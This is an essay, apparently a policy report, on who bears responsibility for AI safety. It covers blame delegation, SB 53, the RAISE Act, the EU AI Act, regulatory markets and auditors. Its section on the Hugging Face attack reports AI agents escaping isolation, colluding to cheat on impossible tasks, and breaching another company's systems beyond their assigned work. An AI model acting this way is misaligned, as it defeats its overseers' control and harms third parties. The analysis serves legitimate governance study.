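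Suppose a politician cares only about blame. If the government does a safety check itself, the check fails with probability p and the politician then gets blame b. If a company does it, these become q and c. The politician will delegate if

q × c < p × b, or q/p < b/c

Delegation is worthwhile as long as it reduces blame by a larger factor than it raises the chance of failure. In the Zurich experiment, it cut the dictator's punishment by a factor of 3.3 (4.27 divided by 1.31), so a politician in that position would accept a threefold increase in the chance of disaster. In the English survey, delegating to a unit of the local government cut blame by a factor of only 1.05, so a politician would accept an increase from 10 to at most 10.5 per cent. The two studies measure blame on different scales, and a small drop on a survey scale might still save some votes, but the gap is too wide to quote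 the laboratory figure alone.

A politician who cares about safety can still make the more dangerous choice. Suppose a check fails 10 per cent of the time if the government does it and 20 per cent if a company does. With the Zurich figures, delegating cuts the politician's expected blame from 0.43 to 0.26. Doing the check directly becomes the better choice only if the politician weighs the harm from a failure, apart from any blame, at 1.65 points or more, about two-fifths of the blame for failing in person.

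Delegating safety to avoid blame differs from free-riding. A government that free-rides on a company's safety work wants that work done well, so it has some reason to check it. If it only wants to avoid blame, it is protected even when the work is bad, and it may prefer not to check, because officials are harder to excuse if they knew of a danger. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are evidence against the US government having only this motive, since each one could leave officials knowing something they would later have to explain. Keeping the framework for early access confidential is more consistent with avoiding blame, although secrecy has other uses.

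A developer can try something similar by asking for rules. If its model later causes a disaster, it can say that it asked Congress to require safeguards and Congress refused. If this excuse cut its blame by a fifth, a company that cared only about blame could let the chance of disaster rise by almost a quarter and still expect less blame than before. No experiment has tested the excuse, and there is reason to doubt that it works very well. The company has not handed its decision to anyone. In Zurich, the players who made the unfair choice lost about 4 points whether the choice was originally theirs or somebody had passed it to them. The company's warnings would also show that it knew about the danger.

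What a company does after asking for regulation can help show whether it is sincere or only wants an excuse. If it only wants an excuse, a request that Congress ignores serves it as well as a law would, so it has no reason to spend money on getting the law passed. Anthropic's $20 million for candidates who favour safeguards is hard to explain by that motive, while OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 is easier to explain.

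### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some of its models, including experimental ones, could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Some of their tasks had accidentally been made impossible, and agents began working together on ways to cheat. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though agents recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, while Hugging Face believed they wanted the answers. Hugging Face said they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity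 failures* (2026).

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. METR praised OpenAI's openness, but also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It said this worry had influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to soften what they write about the company's faults.

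OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" when it announced it on 21 July. In an August report it accepted that its models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and it promised more isolated tests and more monitoring. It did not blame anyone else until California sued. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, then complained that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He was right that the problem is widespread. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of incidents that METR had documented across the major AI companies, though this is a better reason to investigate the others than to excuse OpenAI.

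In Washington the attack led to little more than a bill from Representative Ted Lieu to require a "kill switch" for AI. He could not interest enough of his colleagues in it, according to Parekh's summary of New York Times reporting. The chairman of the responsible House committee said a vote on AI legislation would probably have to wait until 2027. President Trump called the risks a "hoax". This doesn't show that he was avoiding blame, because a president who really believed there was no risk would say much the same and, expecting no disaster, would have no blame to avoid.

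### California's lawsuit

California took the opposite view of who was at fault. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that the company, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

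Bonta's lawyers dismiss talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". As Thompson recommends, they ask who decided to run these models in this test with this much supervision, rather than who is responsible in general for AI escaping control. Their objection that OpenAI removes safeguards from experimental models is weaker than it sounds, because testers often have to do that to find out what a model can do. The better complaint is that the test environment was not secure enough for models without those safeguards.

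The lawsuit also raises the question of whether a company can shift blame to its own AI. After the attack, OpenAI's spokesperson spoke of "misaligned model activity", whereas the complaint calls it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The closest parallel in the Zurich experiment is letting a die decide. Dictators who did this and got the unfair split lost about a third less than those who chose that split themselves, but more than twice as much as those who delegated to a person. An AI agent is somewhere between a die and a person, so the public may blame a developer somewhat less because it didn't intend the attack. That blame may shrink further as agents come to seem more like people.

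According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If so, voters and legislators were judging the company on about a third of the incidents. The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. The orders matter far more than the penalty, which would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each entity. That amount is trivial for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently.

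### Which duties had an owner

The table sets out who was responsible for what when the attack began.

| Duty | Owner in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep the agents inside the test | OpenAI |
| Notice if they got out | OpenAI |
| Protect Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| Decide whether so risky a test should go ahead | OpenAI, with no outside approval |
| Collect reports of AI incidents nationally | Nobody until a federal task force took it on in October |
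| Investigate independently | Nobody; METR came by invitation |
| Penalise the company afterwards | State officials, under general laws on business practices and public nuisance |

OpenAI was clearly responsible for the two duties that failed first, so neither confusion over responsibility nor an attempt by the government to shift it explains the attack. The gaps were in what should happen outside the company before and after the test. To fill one of them, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. According to Parekh, the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, which left it unclear whether the Act covered the attack.

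These gaps could be the result of governments and developers each leaving safety to the other, but there are other possible explanations. Few legislators had imagined that one company's internal test could lead to an attack on another company, so they may never have decided to leave the matter to OpenAI, though this explanation is weaker for the months since.

### Whether the White House accord concentrates blame

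Supporters of the September accord can reasonably reply that if one of the six signatory companies has another breach, it can hardly claim that controlling the model was someone else's job. One clearly responsible party may well take more care than several that can blame each other, and if a government shared the task, the company would have an excuse.

The Zurich experiment partly supports this. When receivers could punish, 8 of the 20 second players who were given the choice were unfair, compared with 5 of 6 when receivers could not. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that blaming the person who decides makes that person behave better, provided that somebody can act on the blame. The accord names the responsible companies but sets no penalty. California's lawsuit is closer to a penalty, but the same administration has been trying to override that state's AI laws.

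The accord is also what one would expect from a government that wanted to shift blame. In the experiment, the more punishment fell on the second player, the less fell on the dictator, who could have made the fair choice but decided not to. Officials can still write rules, inspect tests and stop a release, but they have less reason to when the companies are made responsible for everything. This is true whatever the officials who negotiated the accord intended.

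Companies and governments can each be fully responsible for different things, so a clear duty for one need not excuse the other. The accord partly assigns such a duty within companies by requiring a board committee to see that problems get fixed, though it names no individual director. In government, the most specific assignment so far is Emil Michael's, to set up a system for reporting incidents. If a company reports a breach and nothing happens, people will at least know which official to ask.

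## Laws that make firms write rules and keep them

A law can assign separate safety duties to a company and to its regulator, so that neither can leave the whole job to the other. Braithwaite (1982) proposed one such arrangement in *Enforced Self-Regulation*. Each company would write rules suited to its own business, and outsiders such as campaign groups could comment on them. A government agency would then approve the rules, or send them back if they were too weak. The company would employ independent inspectors to enforce the rules, and the state could punish breaches.

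Braithwaite thought that company inspectors could see much more than officials. One American drug company sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The Australian government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. But Braithwaite thought that companies left to themselves would commonly ignore recommendations that were expensive in the long run.

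He therefore wanted the head of the inspection group to tell the agency whenever managers overruled it, and to face prosecution for failing to do so. Boeing's engineers had no comparable duty when they acted for the FAA. Government inspectors would check that the inspection group was independent and tough enough. The legislature would also set minimum standards, so that a friendly agency could not approve whatever a company wrote.

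Enforced self-regulation is a strict form of management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection in *Management-Based Regulation*. A management-based law makes firms plan how to meet a public goal but lets them choose the means. Other laws prescribe a technology, such as a filter, or limit a result, such as pounds of pollution. Both kinds are difficult to write for AI, because the technology changes quickly and the worst harms are too rare to measure. A duty to plan is easier to write, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that regulators must intervene at several stages and that "good management" is ambiguous.

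### One developer on the enforcement pyramid

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite recommended that regulators begin with persuasion and become tougher only if it fails. They drew the possible responses as a pyramid with persuasion at the broad base, because most cases should end there.

Suppose a licensed AI developer's approved rules require it to finish testing a model for help with biological weapons before its own staff use it. An official learns that staff used a new model for ten days before the tests ended. If the company keeps breaking the rule, the regulator might respond as follows:

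1. **Advice.** The official asks what went wrong and suggests a technical lock that only the testers can open.
2. **Warning.** The company ignores the suggestion and does the same with its next model. The regulator sends a letter describing the breach and the likely penalty.
3. **Civil penalty.** After a third breach, the company pays a fine.
4. **Criminal charge.** Managers conceal a fourth breach, and prosecutors charge the company.
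5. **Suspension.** The company loses its licence until inspectors confirm that the lock works.
6. **Loss of licence.** The company removes the lock again, and the regulator closes its frontier business.

If the company reforms at any stage, the regulator goes back to persuasion. The middle steps matter because a regulator that could only advise or close the company would probably never close it over ten days of early use. The company would know this and could safely ignore the advice.

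This patience makes sense only if everyone can survive the first breach. A regulator should start with tougher measures when a breach could help someone cause an epidemic. The regulator also has to find out about breaches, and regulators in other industries have often struggled to escalate gradually.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives these companies four main tasks:

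- Publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards and their use of outside evaluators.
- Publish a report no later than the release of each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
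- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

A company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, even though no official approved the framework. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models. One had promised not to release any model that dangerous, while the other had promised only to consider the risk carefully. The first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. A company can therefore avoid liability by promising less, as well as by behaving better.

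A company can also change the promises in its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. Public embarrassment may discourage some changes, and the law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, but neither prevents a company from adopting a weaker threshold.

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause training. The promise was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had kept separate from the framework it published to comply with the law. Separating the two lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine, but it also means the company faces no legal penalty for breaking the extra promises.

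Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. If a promised safeguard costs $5 million and the state has an even chance of catching a company that leaves it out, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $500,000. The penalty alone therefore doesn't give the company enough financial reason to adopt the safeguard. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would have raised the highest expected penalty to $5 million, equal to the safeguard's cost. A California Legislature analysis lists the reduction among the late amendments. Bad publicity or penalties for several violations could increase the company's expected loss.

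Legislators also dropped a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, a date that an earlier California State Assembly analysis had described as giving the young auditing industry time to grow. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. Another late change removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, which now cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovers a danger must rely on California's more general protections.

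### The attack that SB 53 missed

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the law, theft of model weights and loss of control count as critical incidents only if they cause death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but only if its behaviour demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

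One of the late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Companies therefore don't have to report every minor malfunction, but the state may not hear about near misses, from which investigators in aviation learn a great deal.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". The request came after an expensive accident, but the duty it asked for would bind OpenAI itself.

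California's November lawsuit against OpenAI cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law in its caption, not SB 53. But it alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to the conduct that SB 53 penalises. The state's Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a state with the power to compel evidence may struggle to learn what happened inside a developer.

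### New York's RAISE Act and federal opposition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments gave the act the same size thresholds as California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and model reports required by the two laws as identical.

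Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained that the first version of the Act would have required an annual independent audit. It also had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. In both states, therefore, stronger bills that included audits became laws that mainly require disclosure.

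New York's law nevertheless improves on California's in two ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, though its definition of an incident is nearly the same as California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can also add rules. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these could include more reporting after an incident. The office could therefore respond to an unexpected event without waiting for legislators, but it is less clear whether it could order a company to adopt a lower threshold for danger.

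Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All such state laws are vulnerable to the federal campaign that President Trump ordered in December 2025. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A carefully worded contract might therefore release a company from a state duty without a vote in Congress.

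### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties that a company cannot remove by rewriting its framework. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

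A Code of Practice spells out these duties. It is an example of co-regulation, in which industry and government write or apply rules together under a legal duty. Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners. The experts produced three drafts before the final version appeared in July 2025. The companies did not have the final say, though critics could reasonably worry that developers had helped to write the rules they would be judged by.

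Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can focus on whether a signatory follows the Code, while a company that refuses to sign must prove its compliance by other means and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act, so a company gains much less by refusing than it would by staying out of a purely voluntary programme.

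The Act also allows the Commission to impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate. The developers therefore negotiated under a threat of regulation that required no new law. In economic models, this kind of threat works best.

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, 3 per cent would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum penalty for a single violation under SB 53.

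### The Commission's first inquiries

The Commission soon began asking developers for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had not sent requests to some providers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them. The Commission was starting near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

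OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

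The Act may not cover either set of incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt this. If they are right, the Commission can punish a company for releasing a dangerous model but may have little power to act when a model escapes before release. California's law is much weaker, but it expressly covers models used inside the company.

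### Who can lower the standard, and who can raise it

The three laws differ most in what happens when a company decides to do less.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company lower its own standard? | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification | Yes, much as in California | Yes, but it must still satisfy the Act |
| Can the authority demand a higher one? | No | It can require more disclosure | Yes |
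| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the authority withdraw a model under this law? | No | No | Yes |
| Who has to notice a problem? | An emergency-services office and the attorney general | A new office in the financial regulator | The AI Office |

Under California's law, a large developer can no longer postpone its framework until its rivals publish theirs. But each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, so a developer can lower its standard because a rival has done so. The state also doesn't have to judge whether any framework is good enough. Newsom defended the law partly by pointing to the lack of a federal one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so at least one government responded to another's inaction by doing more.

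The EU comes closest to Braithwaite's proposal, but only if its officials check on companies. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. That unit is much smaller than Britain's testing institute, which has more than 100 technical staff but no power to compel anyone. The Commission has also appointed 60 independent experts to advise it (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They may know more than the officials, but they cannot replace staff who read a company's reports every week.

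### Evidence that the duties changed behaviour

The best evidence that planning laws can work comes from older industries. Fourteen American states required factories to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals, but generally didn't require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than comparable factories elsewhere, though the difference faded after about six years. Writing a plan may help managers find cheap improvements they had overlooked, but is less likely to persuade them to make expensive ones.

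The early record for AI is similar. As legal deadlines approached, developers expanded their frameworks but mostly weakened their promises to pause. Laws that require a document but let the company decide most of its contents would have roughly this effect, though the companies had also promised frameworks at Seoul.

The laws probably matter more for late reports, such as Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 now requires developers to publish the report by the time they make a covered model available to others. It exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but Google could hardly have claimed that exemption for a model open to the public.

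The effects of European duties may be harder to see in public documents. Mistral signed the Code, yet in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the company. The Code's main reports go to the AI Office, so Mistral could have given officials material that it never published. An audit of published documents would then miss any improvement the law had caused.

### Weak content, compliance costs and lock-in

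According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already had safety frameworks. Critics can therefore argue that the law made an industry practice compulsory but left it weak. SB 53 would let a company publish a framework as weak as those SaferAI scored in 2025, and checking that a company follows weak rules may achieve as little as the audits of Responsible Care did. A defender of SB 53 could reply that legislators can't set sensible minimum standards until they have comparable documents to read. That is a good reason to start with disclosure, but not a good reason to refuse to add standards later.

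Compliance costs are easier to defend. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost a company just above the revenue threshold 0.6 per cent of its revenue, and most covered companies are much larger and already had safety teams. Satisfying several authorities with different deadlines may be a greater burden. New York reduced it by copying California's framework requirements, and California can accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

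Approval in advance would cost more, especially if it caused delay. Braithwaite cited a 1973 comparison in which nuclear construction permits took six months on average when nobody intervened and 29 months when an outside party had full standing. A 29-month review would outlast several generations of AI models. An agency could instead approve a company's general rules once and check individual models against them, though it would need to reopen the rules when a model developed unexpected abilities.

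Rules can also lock in methods that become outdated. Company-written rules are less prone to this than a statute that names particular tests, because companies can revise them, but a company can also use revisions to weaken its safeguards. The thresholds for computing power are more rigid, and a developer may find a way to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The European Commission can change its computing threshold without passing a new law.

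## Private regulators, auditors and insurers paid to check developers

A government that lacks the staff to check AI developers can require them to pay someone else to do it. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and each firm must buy oversight from one of them. Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* because they thought that governments were too slow and had too few engineers to write good technical rules, and that industry standards left too much power with the companies. Jack Clark worked at the time for OpenAI and later for Anthropic, both part of the industry the proposal would regulate.

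### One cycle of a regulatory market

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, give the example of a government that wants to stop frontier models from helping people make biological weapons. The cycle would run roughly like this:

1. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
2. A group of experts sets the standard for a licence. At first this is only a general principle, such as that the tests must justify "high confidence" that a model is safe from this kind of misuse.
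3. Testing companies submit their methods, and the experts license the good ones.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company, pays it and gives it access to the model. The testing company looks for weaknesses and can require changes.
5. The experts keep examining the testing companies' work, and can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence.

The developer therefore pays the tester, and taxpayers mainly fund the expert group. Information also passes from the developer to the tester. The developer knows the most about the model, the tester knows less, and the government knows the least.

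Private regulators are supposed to compete on price and convenience but not on quality, which the licence fixes. This could work for self-driving cars, since officials can compare the accident rates of cars under different regulators. With biological weapons, there may be no attacks to count, so a lenient regulator could have the same record as a strict one for many years. Regulators could then start competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk that private regulators will help companies "cheat on government goals".

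Hadfield and Clark also hope to make the government's job smaller, because it could watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so this would reduce the government's work only slightly, and they concede that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market in regulators. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that the experts would have to run their own tests to know whether the private tests were any good. They could rerun only a sample, but even that requires people who know how to run the tests.

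The original proposal also described free-riding between governments. A poorer country can sensibly accept a regulator that a richer one has already examined, but if many countries do this, governments as a whole may spend too little on oversight.

### Bounties and vigilant incentives

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) simulated a regulatory market with 50 developers and 50 private regulators, based on Han's earlier model of a race between safe and unsafe developers. A good regulator spends 1 unit more than a poor one and catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, while a poor one never does. Developers see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how careful to be.

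The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty pays them 1.2 units for catching unsafe developers. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator 1.2 units, but the government takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe developer. The table shows what a regulator earns after its costs.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
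|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because good checking leaves no offenders to catch, which is also why rewards for catching offenders fail in the simulation by Alalawi and colleagues. A bounty above 1.67 would make good checking profitable if developers were always unsafe, but no bounty is large enough once developers adjust their behaviour to the regulator. When bounties were simulated, regulators stopped investing in good methods and developers acted as if there were no regulatory market. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can have the same flaw if it gives the best ratings to whoever reports the most violations.

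The vigilant incentive rewards good checking only in the bottom row, where the regulator's quality changes what developers do. If developers are always safe, a poor regulator earns more than a good one, so regulators become complacent. If developers are always unsafe, a good regulator keeps its payment only when it catches both developers in a race, which happens 36 per cent of the time. Many, but not all, regulators in the simulation therefore chose to be good where their checking could make a difference.

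For the incentive to work, the payment must be larger than the extra cost of good checking, which is 1 here. It must be larger still if regulators that check poorly sometimes catch unsafe developers too, because those regulators then keep some of the money.

The model assumes that the government always discovers what a regulator missed. If it discovered only half of these failures, a poor regulator in the bottom row would keep 0.6 on average and earn more than a good one. The payment would have to exceed 2 to reverse this, and no payment would be enough if the government never discovered any failures. With the original payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover at least five failures in six. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently, and these figures suggest that the government would have to be very good at this.

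They also compared the market with a government that checks developers directly and is equally good at catching unsafe ones. Direct regulation prevented more unsafe work, but it also slowed developers in cases where risk-taking counts as beneficial in the model. Bova and colleagues prefer the market for this reason. But their calculation, like the one in Han's earlier work, leaves out most of the public's losses, and they find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once harm to outsiders is large enough.

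In the simulation the government pays the incentive, whereas in Clark and Hadfield's proposal the developer pays the regulator. This matters because developers will probably pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably, as Bova and colleagues expect. A government that wanted to use vigilant incentives could collect a levy from developers and pay the regulators itself.

### Verification organisations in American law

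California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, it would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models for three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. Certification might also have protected a developer in court if its model did harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to look for the most lenient certifier.

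Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires a state agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer does and is later sued, the court can consider the audit but doesn't have to accept its conclusions.

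The criteria must take account of conflicts of interest. A verifier may charge the developer a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying more for a favorable verdict, but the developer can still decline to rehire an auditor the next year after a harsh one.

Industry groups had helped to defeat stronger bills. The July analysis *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several attempts to require independent AI audits, none of which had become law. It quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and asked for professional standards first. The Chamber then opposed SB 813 unless it was amended, arguing in part that a seven-person commission could not have enough expertise to set such standards. Each objection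 is reasonable by itself, but auditors have little reason to start businesses until someone has to hire them, so the profession may take a long time to mature if the state waits for it before requiring audits.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, was the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Auditors must have access to the materials they need, and they report on the developer's internal controls and any material failure to comply. State officials can read the reports, and the public gets a summary. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

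However, developers largely write their own safety frameworks, as they do under California's SB 53, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit every year.

A federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published it in June 2026. It would have CAISI license verifiers and require developers to hire one. The verifiers would judge both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. CAISI would receive the results, refer violations to the Attorney General and discipline bad verifiers. Developers could face civil penalties and court injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause in the draft that would restrict state AI laws for three years.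 This could leave Illinois without audits if the federal ones were slow to start.

Other states have been more cautious. Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), an advocacy group that also sponsored SB 813. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot.

### An industry body under government supervision

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a single national body, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. It could pay market salaries, which government agencies can't, and its staff could have security clearances.

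Before releasing a significantly new frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published framework and applied suitable tests. Established audit firms would check these attestations once a year, working from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents". The developer could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report, which would remain confidential. Google wants substantive tests of the models once standards exist.

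Keeping security findings confidential is sensible, but restricting auditors to an agreed set of documents is harder to defend. The breast-implant maker PIP hid its fraud from a certifier that never examined its purchase records. Walker (2026), Google's head of global affairs, also called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, so a developer might be able to avoid them.

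Thomas proposes a tougher version, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them and can ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Members' fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

For AI, Thomas would give this role to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, and require every frontier developer to join. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If the developer released the model without completing them, the forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the forum did nothing, the supervising agency could go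 to court.

This would address developers' fear of being undercut, because all of them would have to follow the same rule. It would also let them agree on safety measures without breaking competition law. Minor rule changes could take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them later. SB 813, by comparison, took 19 months to pass and gives the state until 2028 to publish its first criteria.

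The members could agree on a weak rule. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen, all powerful and all with something to gain from fewer delays. To prevent this, Thomas would rely on independent directors, whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to intervene. He also argues that a dozen firms are easier to watch than thousands, which is true if the supervisor has enough staff and is willing to confront powerful firms.

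### Insurance as a form of regulation

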